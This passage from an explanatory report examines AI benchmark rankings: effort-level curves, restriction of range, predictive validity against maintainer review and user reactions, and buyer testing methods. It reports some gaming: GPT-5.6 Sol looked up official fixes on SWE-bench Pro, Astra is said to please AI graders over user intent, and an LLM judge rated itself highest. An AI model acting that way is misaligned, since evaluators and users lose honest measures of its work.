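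A rising curve can also be misleading. On the original version of SWE-bench Pro, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the project history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore came from looking up the answer more often.

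More effort usually raises a recent model's average score, or at least doesn't lower it. The large, well-supported falls tend to come from particular models or conditions, such as Gemini getting stuck in loops under a 20-step limit.

### What a bend means for buyers and rankings

A model's "max" setting may not give its best score, and a lower setting may not save money. On the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness, switching Astra from max to medium would have raised the cost by 84% and lowered the score by 24 points. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4.

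On easy tasks, though, high effort is often a waste. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the average cost at the top level was up to 42 times that at the lowest. They suggest starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if a check finds the answer is wrong. Compared with always using the top level, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%.

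Part of that gain comes from a second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't allow. A fairer comparison would also allow a retry at the top level. The method also needs a cheap, reliable check.

Listing a single score per model can put models in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort but 73 at xhigh, so a rival that solved 75 would rank below it at high and above it at xhigh. Artificial Analysis compared Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at their top effort settings and put Gemini 4 Carbon one point ahead. If either model did slightly better one level down, the order of their best scores could be different.

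Ranking models by their best scores instead would favour lucky results, as testing many variants does on Arena. Publishing every effort level, with repeat runs and a label on each point, is better. Without labels, a curve like Astra's would be hard to interpret. A line joining its standard runs in order of cost would fall from 59.3% to 17.5% and then rise to 54.8%, because the low-effort run's cost is between those of the xhigh and high runs.

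A curve can bend even when the benchmark is sound. Astra's falling curve on ARC-AGI-3 follows naturally from a test that rewards solving games in few actions. A faulty benchmark can also produce a tidy curve. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 rebuilds old software. On one task it appeared to get only 29 of 31 operations right, until the researchers found that errors in their grader had caused both failures. After they fixed the grader, all five effort levels scored 31 out of 31, and the highest cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

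## Do higher-ranked models do better at real work?

A buyer who picks a model by its index score assumes that the score will carry over to work that no benchmark contains. A ranking's predictive validity is how well it forecasts results outside the test. When predictive validity is high, the higher-ranked of two models will usually also do better on a company's own contracts or code.

Some tests measure a particular job, such as fixing reported bugs, and testers can check them against results on that job. Other tests, such as MMLU, ask multiple-choice questions that aren't useful work themselves but are supposed to measure a wider ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) judges such tests by how well they predict performance on other, related tasks.

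### How well benchmarks predict each other

The best evidence for rankings is that benchmarks mostly agree. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about three-quarters of the time. The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, partly because Epoch AI calculates the index from them.

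This agreement suggests that the tests share a common factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor explained 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. Epoch AI, using newer data and a related method, put the share at about half. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did.

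A model's general level is therefore a sensible first guess at how well it will do on an untested task, but on some tasks that guess will be wrong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave ten models tests adapted from human psychology. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks, though ten models is a small sample. But scores on one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles, were almost unrelated to the benchmark average (a correlation of 0.09).

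Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. But in a deep world the higher-ranked model should also do better at work its developer never thought of, while in a contingent world it does better only if the developer invested in that kind of work. Epoch AI takes the weakness of Claude models in mathematics, despite their strength in coding, as slight evidence for the contingent world. Someone whose work is unusual therefore has more reason to doubt a general ranking than someone who wants help with ordinary programming.

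### Why the top five are harder to predict

The correlations between benchmarks, like the ECI's fit, look stronger because the data cover several years. One dataset in Epoch AI's comparison runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Correlations are usually lower among recent models with similar scores.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula estimates its effect. Let r be the correlation across all models, and u the standard deviation of scores in the smaller group divided by the standard deviation among all models. Then

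correlation within the group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The table applies the formula to two overall correlations. It also gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two models in the group does better on the new task:

| Spread of the group compared with all models | Correlation (0.90 overall) | Higher scorer does better | Correlation (0.73 overall) | Higher scorer does better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
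| 100% | 0.90 | 86% | 0.73 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% | 0.47 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.38 | 62% | 0.21 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.11 | 53% |

In mid-November 2026, the leading models scored 65, 62, 60 and 59 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the standard deviation for the whole field were 13, these models would be in the 20% row. The index could then separate strong models from weak ones very well and still be only a little better than a coin toss at picking the better of two leading models.

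### Comparing scores with outcomes

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, directly tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that need common sense about people, language, time or physical objects. They then left out one family at a time and predicted its results from those of the others, to test whether the predictions would hold for new models that aren't closely related to known ones. The benchmarks predicted results consistently for only a narrow subset of the eight tasks. Revised versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order and predicted no better than the originals.

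Those eight tasks are still tests, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) used a real outcome. Models predicted how much money new ventures would raise, and the researchers later compared the predictions with the actual amounts. Of three benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam clearly predicted which models would forecast well. If a model scored one standard deviation higher on that test, the correlation between its predictions and the actual amounts was about 0.15 higher. The results for MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench are harder to interpret, because models that do well on one of the three benchmarks tend to do well on all of them.

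In programming, a natural measure of real work is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Each model's adjusted score is its approval rate divided by this 68%, so an approval rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%.

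Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. The opposite error was rare, since the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch in only 1 of 27 cases that the maintainers checked. (It may be more common elsewhere. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them for one particular solution.)

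These results suggest that the order of closely ranked models could change, although a lower score for every model doesn't by itself change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 patches that passed the tests, GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Opus 4 had 60. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models', so it might not keep second place after a maintainer's review. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected patch.

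FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to close this gap. Artificial Analysis says it tests whether a maintainer would merge the change, although a program and an LLM judge decide this instead of a maintainer.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that people who use the model will work faster. In an experiment published in 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The experiment compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show whether a higher-ranked model would have helped more. A trial that randomly assigned workers a higher-ranked or lower-ranked model would test this much better.

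### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, did better on indices than with many of its users. It scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and it came first on SemiAnalysis' GDPx.

Eight minutes after GPT-6.2 launched, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) ("Soaring scores, failed real-world tests: the new GPT-6.2 exposes OpenAI's weak spot"). Theo Browne, who has a large following among developers, wrote a long post about why he hated it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it unstable and odd, and said it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a noticeable improvement.

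Shumer does not habitually criticize OpenAI. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) wrote in September that the previous model "won me back" and praised its grasp of what users want. He therefore preferred the model that scores 5 points lower.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the new models get stuck in loops, give up on tasks too soon and write confusing summaries. One coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. But testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

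More specific rankings match the complaints better than the overall index does. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released on the same day, scored 3 points lower on that index than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers on one test.

### Bad at following intent, or too good for the tasks?

Mowshowitz thinks that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants. He adds that it seems good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant. Benchmark tasks usually state their requirements in writing, while people at work often leave out much of what they want, so an index could easily miss this weakness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at launch that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to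 work with".

Kan and colleagues argue that most of the online critics don't work on problems hard enough to show what Astra can do. Easy tasks can hide differences between models. On *SvelteBench Visualization*, a coding leaderboard, 39 models tie at 100% and GPT-6.2 Astra is 41st with 98.9%. But if the tasks were simply too easy, users should have found Astra about as good as its rivals, not worse. Kan and colleagues partly accept this, since they also call OpenAI's new models extremely unpleasant to work with and Astra bad at software engineering.

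Astra's first place on their own benchmark is also weaker evidence of raw intelligence than it seems. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If all 11 fields count equally, that difference accounts for 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point overall lead. Much of Astra's gain on these tasks came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data, which is good behaviour but not a sign of greater intelligence. However, OpenAI also led the ranking without alignment, so Astra's strength is not limited to that field.

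Another explanation is that the new models use less reasoning. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) uses data from Agent Duel, micjm's system for comparing coding agents on developers' real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had used about as much reasoning as their opponents on the same tasks, but both 6.2 models used far less. A drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for Astra, and even less often for Sol. The new models could still score high on the index because Artificial Analysis ranks models at their top effort settings, while people may use lower ones.

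Finally, some reviewers may have tested an unfinished product. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. Ten days after launch, Mowshowitz still described the feedback as mostly negative, though some of it may have come from the early tests.

A blind experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect easy and hard requests from real work and give each to the models in two versions, one in the user's own words and one with every requirement spelled out. If Astra is bad at guessing intent, spelling out the requirements should remove most of its disadvantage. If the critics' tasks are too easy, Astra should tie on the easy requests and win on the hard ones, however they are worded. Repeating the test at a higher effort level would show whether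 too little reasoning explains the results. The early reviewers could also rerun their old tasks on the released version.

### Do buyers choose the top models?

Market share seems like a good test of a ranking, because customers know their work and spend their own money. In one week of August 2026, six models produced about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. Their average score on the Intelligence Index, weighted by use, was about 77% of the top score, so most of the work went to lower-ranked models.

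But the six models cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5, so customers may choose one of them even if they agree that Fable 5 is better. The data also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Current market shares also partly reflect old rankings, because a company that has written its prompts and checks around one model may keep it long after a better one appears. Counting tokens also favours wordy models. GPT-6.2 Astra uses 22% fewer tokens per task than GPT-6 Astra, so if every GPT-6 Astra customer switched to it for the same work, their token count would fall by 22%.

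Choices between models with the same price are more informative. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same per token and come from the same company. If many customers tried the new model and went back to the old one, neither token prices nor habit would easily explain the switch back.

### Testing a ranking on your own tasks

A buyer can use a leaderboard to choose three or four candidates, then compare them on real work, which can be cheap. *The Complete LLM Leaderboard* (Yau, 2026) ran 17 models on 28 everyday tasks for about $30. GLM-5.3 passed all 28 and eight other models passed 27, so first place depended on a single task. The 95% interval for a score of 27 out of 28 runs from 82% to 99%, which is too wide to separate these models.

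Comparing two answers to the same request usually reveals more than marking each one as a pass or a fail. The number of comparisons a buyer needs depends on how often the better model really wins. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the buyer needs roughly this many comparisons, not counting ties:

| Share of comparisons the better model wins | Comparisons needed |
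| --- | --- |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

About 50 comparisons are therefore enough to find a large difference. If neither model is clearly ahead by then, the difference is probably small enough that the buyer can choose the cheaper one.

The tasks should be a random sample of recent requests in their original wording, including the vague ones. If the buyer picks memorable tasks or tidies up the prompts, the test will miss the kind of problem people reported with Astra. Each model should run in the software and at the effort level the buyer would pay for.

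The people who will use the answers should judge them, with the models' names removed and the order shuffled. An LLM judge is cheaper but may favour its own answers. In Yau's test, Claude Fable 5 gave itself 9.3 out of 10 and gave the models it judged independently 8.6 to 8.7. Its answers may have been better, but its own scores can't establish that.

Refusals, timeouts and abandoned tasks should count as failures. The buyer should also record how long people spend checking and correcting each answer, because that time can easily cost more than the model. 极客公园 puts the average cost per Intelligence Index task at $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, Astra would have to save about three minutes of corrections per task to make up for its higher price than Sol, and Fable 5.2 would have to save about 23 minutes compared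 with Astra.

Short tasks won't reveal every problem. The project that reportedly got worse under GPT-6.2 did so over several days. Before signing a long contract, a buyer should also let the best one or two models work on a copy of a real project for a week.
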